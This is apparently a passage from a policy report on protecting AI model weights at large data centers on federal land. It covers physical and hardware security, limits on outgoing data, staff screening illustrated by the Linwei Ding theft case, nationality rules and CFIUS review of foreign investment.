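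A government that helped design a site's defenses would find it awkward to penalize the operator if those defenses failed. The five-gigawatt size threshold is also high, at nearly five times the computing power of New Carlisle, the largest site Epoch AI listed in November 2026. The hypothetical 300-megawatt cluster would be far too small to meet it, although its model weights could be just as worth stealing.

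### The site perimeter

At SL3, guards or locks protect the data center at all times, and staff search it regularly for intruders and unauthorized devices. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the much stricter rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. If protected material is out in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

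The building also has to keep signals from escaping. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes side-channel attacks, in which a spy measures fan power, processor noise or electromagnetic fields to learn what a machine is doing. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks around systems that process the weights, with 100 decibels of attenuation, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

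These rules would be burdensome in a cluster where hardware fails every day. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the protected areas unescorted. Two of them would have to be present at all times, and they would have to escort every repair technician. An operator could reduce visits by leaving broken machines in place until a scheduled repair round, but some chips would sit idle until then.

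### The hardware supply chain

The American Security Project reports that American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from China. The Action Plan called for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI. A contract term needs to be more precise, since a part can carry an American brand, be made in China and receive software updates from a third country. WilmerHale advises developers to find out where each critical system's hardware and software are designed, made, updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns the vendor.

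A product's origin is only a rough guide to its safety, because an attacker can tamper with an American product during manufacture or delivery. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a device. The SL5 draft would therefore also require the operator to inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery. Encrypted traffic between facilities would have to pass through two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a hidden flaw in one would not expose the data.

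### Building controls

Cooling, fire suppression, door access and power distribution all depend on small industrial computers, which often have weaker protection than the AI servers. The American Security Project warns that attackers could manipulate the timing of computing jobs to make a single site's power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which could destabilize the local grid. A 100-megawatt swing would be a third of the hypothetical cluster's total load.

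A condition on these systems should at least require the operator to list every remote connection, including those vendors use for maintenance, and close the ones it does not need. The condition must also name the responsible company, which at a rented site is usually the landlord and not the AI developer.

### Encryption in use

Ordinary encryption protects data only in storage or in transit. Chips have to decrypt model weights to compute with them, and an attacker who controls the host machine may be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted. Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the host cannot read. The chip can also prove cryptographically that it is running approved software before anyone sends it the weights.

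RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production. By March 2025, according to IFP, it worked across a rack of Nvidia's latest chips but not yet robustly across a whole cluster. A year later, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on a protected area in the host's CPU to isolate memory, and that vendors did not claim their commercial products could withstand physical attack.

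An agency could require confidential computing today, but should not treat it as protection against a technician with the tools and time to tamper with the hardware. The features needed to stop such an attack have to go into the chip's design years before delivery. A government that attaches a condition to one lease has little influence over Nvidia's plans, but chip makers would have more reason to comply if it attached the same condition to every subsidized site.

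### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, no one acting alone can copy the weights, change the access rules or use the master keys. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works without the other.

The hypothetical cluster shows the benefit. The chance that at least one of the 400 people turns against the operator in a given year is 33%. The chance that at least two do is only about 6%, or about 0.5% with 100 people, and those two would also have to find each other.

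A two-person approval rule can fail if an intelligence service uses one recruited engineer to recruit a second, or if a hacker controls two employees' computers. A more ordinary danger is that the second person approves every request without reading it. RAND addresses part of this problem by requiring staff to use the weights only through restricted software, which makes the weights difficult to copy even for someone with permission to use them.

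### Limits on outgoing data

The large size of model weights helps defenders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the site, a thief who has defeated every other defense still needs time to copy the weights out.

The time needed to transfer a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Weights of 2 terabytes contain 16 trillion bits.

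| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
| --- | --- |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5.1 years |

At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a home internet connection, a thief could copy the model weights over a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take 185 days, which gives defenders time to notice and leaves the thief with an older model. A thief could cut this to 93 days by compressing weights stored in 16 bits to 8 bits, and the compressed model may work nearly as well.

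Thiergart and colleagues require this kind of physical limit on weight enclaves but leave the operator to set the number according to the model's size. Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security sites. A government condition could specify a minimum time for copying the full weights, for example 180 days, so that the limit would adjust automatically to the model's size.

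RAND's experts argued heatedly over limiting how much data can leave a site. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Much depends on what the site does. At about 4 bytes per token of text, a 1-megabit connection can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team. But a public service that sends a billion people 1,000 tokens each per day must send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights. Spreading the service over 50 sites lowers the limit each one needs, but a thief with access to all of them could take a fiftieth of the weights from each.

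The SL5 draft would also hinder training across several sites. The sites have to exchange huge amounts of data, and any data above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

Even a strict limit on outbound data rates doesn't prevent every kind of theft. Someone can carry a 2-terabyte file out on a pocket-sized drive, and an intruder can copy it slowly over the network. The Volt Typhoon hackers spent ten months inside a Massachusetts utility, which would have been months longer than they needed to copy the file at 1 megabit a second, so the operator still needs to detect intruders. The limit also doesn't protect a developer's know-how, some of which can leak through a glimpse of a screen, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

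### Cost and delay

Few cost estimates have been published. The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need an additional $2 billion of investment by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing capacity. At that ratio of 0.4%, defenses for the hypothetical $9 billion cluster would cost $36 million, which probably reflects basic protection. The previous section assumed that strict protection would cost five times as much, plus $30 million a year, and a site with shielded racks and sealed rooms might cost even more.

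Security measures delay a project most when they are added late. An operator can add a limit on outgoing data to an existing site, but shielding and sealed walls have to be designed into the building. The SL5 Task Force's six-month target assumes the company has already done this slow work. An agency unsure whether it will ever need SL5 could require the building features now and leave the daily restrictions for later.

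RAND warned in a separate report on the government's role in AI security that strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Those barriers matter less on federal land, since the Air Force already accepts only bidders that have built three large data centers.

### Distillation and newly found flaws

A rival can obtain much of a model's ability without access to the weights. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but making it requires only ordinary customer access. If a rival needed 10 billion tokens of answers, the text would take up 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of the weights. A 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry it in under four days.

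On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

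If the official is right, guarding the weights of a model that anyone can query protects less of its value than the effort would suggest. Weight protection is still worthwhile for unreleased models, because rivals cannot query them. It also prevents a thief from removing a model's safeguards and running it without monitoring. RAND's scale includes some defenses against distillation, such as a limit on queries per account, but a company can open many accounts. A landlord's security condition has little effect on distillation anyway, since the queries may go to a copy of the model in another data center.

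The other difficulty is that standards become outdated, and AI is speeding this up. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) described organizations racing to patch flaws that AI had found. A rule that allowed 30 days to install a critical patch might have been reasonable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, but it is much less reasonable if an AI model can do it in an afternoon. Some standards also discourage quick patching. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a particular version of an encryption product, so an urgent patch can leave the operator with an uncertified version.

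Physical separation and hardware limits on outgoing data stay effective longer than other measures because they still work when the software behind them has an unknown flaw. For the other measures, a 50-year lease should refer to the current edition of a standard and let the agency add urgent requirements. Bidders will charge for the uncertainty about future requirements, but a lease that specified the 2026 editions would still require them in 2076.

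## Screening the people who have access

Even a site with strict hardware limits has a few people who can approve a copy of the model weights, change the access rules or switch off an alarm. A screening condition requires someone to investigate these people before they get access, and perhaps to keep checking them afterward. Under the Air Force's plan to move the base fence, the developer would have to write its own screening rule.

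### From commercial checks to Top Secret

The times below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks federal vetting, and from ClearanceJobs, a trade site that reported official figures for contractors' employees.

| Screening | What investigators look at | Average time | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial background check | Criminal records, past jobs, degrees, sometimes credit | Usually days | Any employer, with the applicant's consent |
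| Public-trust investigation | Federal records, finances and conduct, with interviews for high-risk jobs | 57 days (moderate risk) or 82 days (high risk), before the decision | Agencies, for their own staff and contractors |
| Secret clearance | Similar records, plus foreign ties | 197 days, including the decision | Companies with a government sponsor |
| Top Secret clearance | All of these, plus interviews with people who know the applicant | 243 days, including the decision | Companies with a government sponsor |

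A commercial background check finds convictions and fake degrees. It rarely covers records in other countries and never covers intelligence files, so it is weak against a foreign intelligence service that recruits someone with a clean past.

Public-trust positions are jobs that someone could abuse in ways that damage trust in the government but not national security. They matter here because an agency can investigate someone thoroughly without giving that person access to secrets. The federal government is moving from five tiers of investigation to three, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Under the new system, a high-risk public-trust job requires the same tier of investigation as a Top Secret clearance.

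### How a clearance works

A company's staff can't use personal security clearances until the company has a facility clearance, which is a finding that it can protect secrets. To get one, the company must first be sponsored by a government agency or by a contractor that already has a clearance. A foreign shareholder complicates the facility clearance, and the company may have to appoint cleared directors.

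The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86. It covers about ten years of homes and jobs, along with foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. The government has started to replace it and two other forms with a single questionnaire, but had collected only a few hundred of the new forms by the end of June 2026.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most investigations. For a Secret clearance, investigators mainly check records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbors.

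An official called an adjudicator then decides under 13 federal guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances, criminal conduct, outside activities and misuse of computers. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, including how long ago something happened and whether the applicant was honest about it. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. DCSA (2025) says it makes 85% of federal clearance decisions.

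The next stage is continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new problems. It has almost entirely replaced reinvestigating people every several years. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. The weak point is following up on alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows the backlog of alerts awaiting investigation growing from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. Contractors complained that they had no reliable timeline for resolving these cases, and some of the people flagged were still working in trusted positions.

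### Waiting times and denial rates

For contractor staff, the decision now takes longer than the investigation, at 126 of the 243 days for Top Secret and 117 of the 197 for Secret. Government-wide figures for early 2026 are much lower, at 148 days for high-risk cases and 85 for moderate-risk ones, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that they also include a very large number of military recruits. All such figures deserve some caution because GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, though officials have since revised the method behind most of the errors.

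The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of people start work before the final screening decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most revealing records. In the spring of 2026, these checks took about 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. A data center could also let new staff start after a preliminary check, on work that gives them no access to the model weights.

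Fiscal year 2015 is the last for which the intelligence director's office named the agencies when it published clearance denial rates. That year the CIA denied 8.5% of initial applicants, the National Security Agency 6.1% and the FBI 0.1%, according to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a recruitment site's summary. The gap is weak evidence of how strict each agency is, because the FBI may drop unsuitable applicants before they reach a clearance decision. The Federation of American Scientists reported a similar official warning about an earlier set of rates, in which the National Security Agency's was 9.2%.

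Financial problems are the usual reason for denying a clearance. ClearanceJobs reported that in one year's set of 627 published appeals, they outnumbered all other issues combined. Debt can make someone easier to bribe, but it is a poor warning sign for a well-paid engineer who might be tempted by a senior job and shares in a rival company.

### Why a company cannot clear its own staff

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows an agency to request a clearance only for someone with a demonstrated, foreseeable need to see classified information. It rules out clearing people just so they can move around a restricted area more easily. Model weights that a company produces with its own money are normally not classified, because classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. An AI developer may therefore be unable to get Top Secret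 investigations for its staff, even if it is willing to pay for them.

A contract could solve part of the problem if the agency that leases the land also gave the operator classified threat reports or government encryption equipment. The staff who handled them would then have a genuine need. Other workers would still have no such need, and an agency that invented one for them would violate the order.

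Extending federal vetting to people because they have access to model weights would take a new executive order or a statute. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether employees of private companies may have access to weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and they need its approval because of the material itself, not only because of any secrets they might learn. Congress could create a similar authorization for model weights above some level of capability. It would also have to decide who pays for the screening, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would need more investigators to avoid adding to its backlog.

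Public-trust investigations look like the easier option, but an agency would still need authority to investigate a tenant's employees, who work for neither the agency nor one of its contractors in the ordinary sense. The Institute for Progress proposed that the government help with screening, and any help beyond advice would also require one of these legal changes.

### Sorting 400 people by access

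An operator does not need to investigate everyone equally. It can work out what each person is able to do and reserve the deepest checks for those who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards. For the hypothetical cluster, the result might look like this:

| Group | People | What they can do | Screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key holders | 20 | Approve copies of the weights, change access rules, switch off monitoring | Equivalent to Top Secret, with continuous vetting |
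| Engineers and researchers | 80 | Change training code, use the weights through restricted software, read design documents | Equivalent to high-risk public trust, with disclosure of outside work |
| Technicians | 200 | Repair machines in pairs, without keys or passwords to the weights | Equivalent to moderate-risk public trust |
| Cleaners, builders and vendors' staff | 100 | Enter the halls with an escort | Commercial check |

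The numbers are invented, but they show why sorting is worth the effort. If 15% of the 400 staff leave each year, the operator has to replace 60 people. If each replacement waits 243 days, about 40 positions, a tenth of the workforce, are empty or restricted at any time. Sorting reduces that to about nine, or somewhat more once decision times for the two middle groups are included. At the National Security Agency's 2015 denial rate, full screening of all 400 would also reject about 24 people, compared with one of the 20 key holders.

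Reducing the number of people with access also lowers the risk more than vetting could. Under the earlier assumption that one person in a thousand turns against the operator each year, the chance that at least one of 400 people does so in a year is 33%. Vetting that halved the rate would lower this to 18%. If only 20 people could copy the weights, the chance would be 2%, even with no improvement in vetting. To achieve the same with 400 people, vetting would have to screen out about 95% of those who would otherwise turn.

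Screening only works if the list of people with access is right, and job titles are a bad guide to who belongs on it. A technician who updates the software on a network card may be able to reach data that a senior manager can't. An engineer who schedules computing jobs might be able to run one that reads the model's weights. The operator has to test what each account and key can actually do, and repeat the test, because people change jobs and keep their old permissions. The list also has to include the AI developer's employees who log in from elsewhere, who may outnumber the landlord's staff on site.

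### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft from an AI data center program was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. His work on software that helped AI chips run efficiently gave him legitimate access to confidential material about Google's training clusters.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips, the software that assigns work to them and a specialized network card. The charges concern this know-how, not model weights.

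Less than a month after Ding's first upload, the chief executive of a Chinese startup emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus stock. By May 2023 Ding had founded a separate company in China. He did not tell Google about either company. A document he circulated to his company's chat group described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

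Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not search his older activity until about December 29, after it learned that he had presented his company at a Beijing investor conference. It then found the 1,000 files, 19 months after the first upload. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his usual building on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

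In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Unlike trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his ruling that the evidence "merely suggested" an intent to make money off that government.

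The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each of the seven counts carried up to ten years, so the maximum penalties are a poor guide to how much criminal law deters insiders. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

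### Screening compared with monitoring

Screening at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding. He joined Google three years before the first known upload, and nothing in the indictment suggests he was planning a theft in 2019. A clearance requirement would have kept him out, but only because non-citizens normally cannot hold a clearance.

Continuous vetting might have helped a little. Its checks of criminal and credit records would not have revealed that Ding was uploading PDFs. But cleared staff also have to report foreign travel and outside employment, and Ding spent nearly five months in China during the period of the uploads. These reporting rules depend largely on staff being honest. Google's employment agreement already prohibited outside work that conflicted with its business, and Ding broke it without telling anyone.

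Ordinary access limits also failed to stop Ding, because Google restricted the stolen material to employees whose duties related to it, and his did. The limits on outgoing data that protect model weights would have been useless too. If the 2,000 or so pages that prosecutors described at trial averaged 100 kilobytes each, a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry them in under half an hour. Ding spread his uploads over almost a year, averaging about three files a day.

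Google's logs contained the evidence. The company recorded file transfers and used both software and analysts to look for suspicious behavior, but it seems not to have connected the pattern until an outside event prompted a search. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have closed the route Ding used. Requiring an immediate search of a person's full history after any confirmed leak might also have helped. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which means he did so after the December 8 interview. A full search on the day of the interview could have led Google to involve the FBI before he made that copy.

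Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch. But court cases cover only the thefts someone noticed, so they don't show how many insiders good screening deterred or turned away.

Clearances alone don't prevent insider theft. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had Top Secret clearances when they took classified documents. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counted more than 800 security violations at cleared contractor facilities in fiscal year 2025, although a violation can be a careless mistake. A government with limited leverage over an operator would probably do better to require blocked uploads, complete logs and prompt searches than a clearance for everyone. Deep screening is most useful for the key holders, since they can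 tamper with the logs.

### Nationality rules

Vetting assesses an individual's record, while nationality rules restrict people because of their citizenship or immigration status, regardless of their record. US law handles vetting and nationality rules separately.

Under the export regulations that BIS enforces, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This "deemed export" can happen in a conversation or when someone looks at a drawing. BIS treats an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons, so the rule mainly affects staff on temporary visas.

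Whether the employer needs a license depends on the technology and the country. Using a cluster does not in itself reveal how to design its chips. BIS's October 2022 controls on advanced AI chips also excluded deemed exports from the new license requirement, although older controls on chip technology still applied. Export law therefore may not keep certain nationalities away from a cluster, and a government that wants to exclude them has to write the restriction into a license or contract, as the US government did in Microsoft's license for the UAE.

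Anti-discrimination law limits the screening an operator can do on its own initiative. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on national origin. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizens.

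The immigration act allows discrimination by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An operator whose lease specifies "citizens only" can probably rely on this exception. An operator whose lease requires only "adequate personnel security" may be breaking the law if it decides to hire only citizens. An agency that wants to follow the export rules should specify "US persons", a category that includes green-card holders and refugees, and state which jobs the restriction covers.

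### Talent, profiling and dissent

A broad nationality rule could exclude many top AI researchers at US institutions. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 38% of the top-tier researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and some of these researchers have since become US citizens. Top Chinese researchers also tend to stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still doing so.

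Role-based screening answers much of this objection. In the hypothetical cluster, a citizens-only rule for key holders would affect 20 of 400 jobs, and researchers of any nationality could still run experiments through restricted software. The delay is harder to avoid. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process. An AI researcher with several offers is even less likely to wait eight months, so the provisional start matters more for these jobs than for most federal jobs.

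Another objection is that screening for Chinese espionage turns into suspicion of Chinese people. Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. In 2022, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program of prosecutions over Chinese espionage and theft, after critics accused it of treating researchers with Chinese ties as suspects.

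The usual reply is to judge people by their conduct, not their origin, and there are practical reasons to do so. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files from a company working on missile-detection technology, was a dual citizen of the United States and China, according to the Department of Justice, so a citizens-only rule would have let him in. Anthony Levandowski stole secrets about Google's self-driving cars and went on to an American rival, according to the department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Two cases cannot establish how risk varies with nationality, but they show that a nationality check can miss people who steal from their employers.

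Judging people by their conduct reduces profiling but does not end it. Under the federal guidelines on foreign influence, screeners consider relatives abroad because a foreign government can threaten them, and this affects immigrants more because they have more relatives abroad. An operator can limit the unfairness by asking everyone the same questions, giving written reasons for a rejection and allowing an appeal. It can also move someone with a worrying family tie to a job with less access instead of dismissing them.

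Screening could also discourage staff from speaking up. Security teams treat a grievance against the employer as a warning sign, and an engineer who believes a model is dangerous may well have one. If a manager can cut off that engineer's access on vague reliability grounds, colleagues will learn to keep quiet. Heavy monitoring adds to the problem because the logs can show who contacted a regulator.

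In the federal system, a 2012 presidential directive prohibits officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for protected whistleblowing. The protection is imperfect because courts have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. A private screening scheme would not automatically include even this protection, so the lease would have to state that a report to Congress, a regulator or an inspector general is never a reason to withdraw access. It would also have to assign decisions about withdrawing access to someone outside the employee's chain of command and provide a reporting channel that the operator can't read. Someone who took confidential files to a journalist would still be at risk, and it is hard to write a rule that protects that person without also giving an excuse to someone who steals files.

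## How CFIUS reviews foreign investors

Staff screening does not cover shareholders, who can read board papers without applying for site access. The US government examines foreign shareholders mainly through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Its members are seven departments and two White House offices, and the Treasury chairs it. The Defense and Energy departments, which offer federal land for data centers, are members. CFIUS can clear an investment, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president, who can block it.

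### Investments that CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an existing US business, whatever that business does. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a facility or appointing senior managers, and no fixed percentage of shares defines it. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), gives examples. An investor with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only special rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto on selling the whole company.

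If the investor would not have control, CFIUS can review the stake only if the company is a sensitive business (a "TID US business" in the rules, for technology, infrastructure and data) and the investor gets more than a financial return. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, an investor meets the second condition by receiving important nonpublic technical information, a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, or a say in substantive decisions beyond voting the shares. Even a 4% stake can qualify if it comes with a board observer.

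CFIUS can also review a foreign person's purchase or lease of land near listed military sites, even if the deal doesn't include a business. The distance limit is one mile for many bases and up to 100 miles for some. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a majority Chinese-owned company, to sell a site within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and remove its cryptocurrency-mining computers. MineOne had not notified CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip.

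### When an AI data center counts as sensitive

No US rule makes a data center sensitive because of its size or its use for training AI models, but some European countries do set size thresholds. Gao (2026), in *算力即控制权* ("Computing power is control"), reports that the Netherlands requires a filing when an investor acquires at least 30% of the votes in a data center of 50 megawatts or more. In Germany, an investment in a data center as small as 3.5 megawatts can come under review.

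The American test depends on what the company does. To qualify on technology grounds, a company must produce, design, test, manufacture or develop something whose export the government controls. A company that only buys and uses controlled chips does not qualify, even if it buys 100,000 of them. A company that designs its own AI chips would probably qualify, and one that writes its own encryption software might. A company that develops AI models would qualify if BIS controlled the export of their weights. The Biden administration issued such a control for the most advanced unpublished models in January 2025, but that May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

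The infrastructure test uses a list. Vorys' *Appendix A New CFIUS Regulations 2020* reproduces the entry for data centers at the landing points of submarine cables, and Wiggin and Dana's *Simplified Critical Infrastructure Matrix* (2020) includes internet services and fiber-optic cables that directly serve listed military installations. The list also covers power plants that directly supply such installations, so a company that builds the kind of power plant the Army requested in November 2026 could become a sensitive business because of its generators, regardless of how it uses its chips.

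A company also counts as sensitive if it keeps certain kinds of personal data, such as health or financial records, on more than a million people. The developer of a popular chatbot may well meet that threshold, but a data-center landlord that never sees its tenants' data probably does not. So two foreign funds with identical stakes, one in the landlord and one in the developer, could face different rules even though both have invested in the same cluster.

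CFIUS may have the legal power to review a deal without having much interest in it. According to a Morgan Lewis analysis summarized in PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), CFIUS is likely to give particular scrutiny to data centers with advanced computing technology or large stores of sensitive data.

### What falls outside

Purely passive foreign investment is mostly exempt from CFIUS review. Under the investment-fund rule published on GovInfo, the minority-stake rules don't cover a foreign investor in a fund run by an American manager if the investor has no power over the fund's decisions and no access to technical information. Foreign pension funds could therefore supply much of the money at Fort Bliss and Dugway through the developers' investment funds without a CFIUS review.

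An ordinary loan is also exempt, even if the borrower pledges its data center as security. CFIUS will consider the loan only when a default or similar event could soon give the lender control or shares with sensitive rights. The rules treat a lender as a shareholder if it gets a board seat and a share of the profits from the start.

Newly built facilities are a larger gap. A foreign company that buys empty land, hires builders and orders chips has not acquired an existing US business. Gao cites the Saudi company DataVolt's plan to invest about $20 billion in US AI data centers and energy infrastructure. Much of that investment could go unreviewed if DataVolt builds new facilities away from listed military sites. In his America First Investment Policy of February 2025, President Trump promised to work with Congress to strengthen CFIUS's authority over new facilities.

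CFIUS also does not review customers, because renting computing time is not an investment. A foreign AI company that owns no share in a cluster could therefore use most of its capacity without CFIUS review, though export controls may still apply. Public support does not change these rules. Accepting a grant or a federal lease does not make a company a sensitive business or require it to file.

### Filing and review

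Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires them in two cases. The first is when the company makes controlled technology that it would need a license to export to the investor, and this can apply even to a small stake. The second is when a government-backed investor buys into a sensitive business. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, the investor must be acquiring at least 25% of the votes, and a foreign government must hold at least 49% of the investor. In both cases the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal. Certain investors from a short list of allied countries are exempt from these requirements and from the minority-stake rules. In 2025 the list included Britain and Canada but not Japan or the UAE.

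| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration (a short form) | 30 days | Clearance, no conclusion, or a request for a full notice |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the president |
| President's decision | 15 days | Permission, or an order to stop or undo the deal |

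Reviews can run past these time limits. If the companies and CFIUS have not agreed on conditions by the deadline, the companies can withdraw the notice and file again, which restarts the time limits. Lapses in government funding also paused the time limits on 2025 cases for more than 120 days in total.

Clearance gives the investor a "safe harbor", meaning CFIUS cannot reopen the deal unless someone made a material misstatement or materially broke the conditions. An investor cleared for a minority stake can still face a new review if it later buys more shares with additional rights. CFIUS's power to call in deals that nobody filed never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out, so a company has a reason to file even when it doesn't have to.

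The latest annual figures come from CFIUS itself and cover filings made in 2025.

| Result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Declarations | 140, of which CFIUS cleared 92 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which 51 were filed again |
| Deals abandoned over security concerns or terms | 7 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
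| Presidential prohibitions | 2 |

Most investors who file therefore get through review without conditions. CFIUS reports a higher mitigation figure, 25 notices or 12%, but this includes temporary measures and conditions on deals that the parties abandoned. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) links the fall in several mitigation measures partly to the funding lapses and says that having fewer agreements also fits the administration's aim of speeding up investment. But the risk of a very bad outcome has grown. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counted four presidential decisions in 2024 and 2025, compared with five in the previous eight years.

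In 2025, CFIUS received only six notices and two declarations in the business category that covers computing infrastructure and web hosting. Some data center deals probably appear under real estate or other categories. Still, eight filings is few for an industry that was raising hundreds of billions of dollars, which suggests that much of its foreign money was invested passively or went into new buildings.

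### The clauses of a national security agreement

When CFIUS finds a risk that it can reduce, it usually negotiates a national security agreement, a binding contract between the companies and several government agencies. The contracts are normally confidential, but the annual report lists the types of terms that CFIUS used in 2025. At the hypothetical cluster, they might look like this:

| Clause | Possible requirement |
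| --- | --- |
| Access limits | The fund's staff cannot log in, read technical documents or visit without approval |
| Security officer | The government approves the person who runs compliance and deals with the agencies |
| Directors | A government-approved US citizen joins the board and leads a security committee that excludes the fund's director |
| Data location | Weights, logs and backups stay in the United States, and the company cannot move them if the government objects |
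| Suppliers | Only authorized vendors provide network equipment and remote maintenance |
| Reporting | The company files annual reports, discloses suspected breaches and pays for an independent audit |
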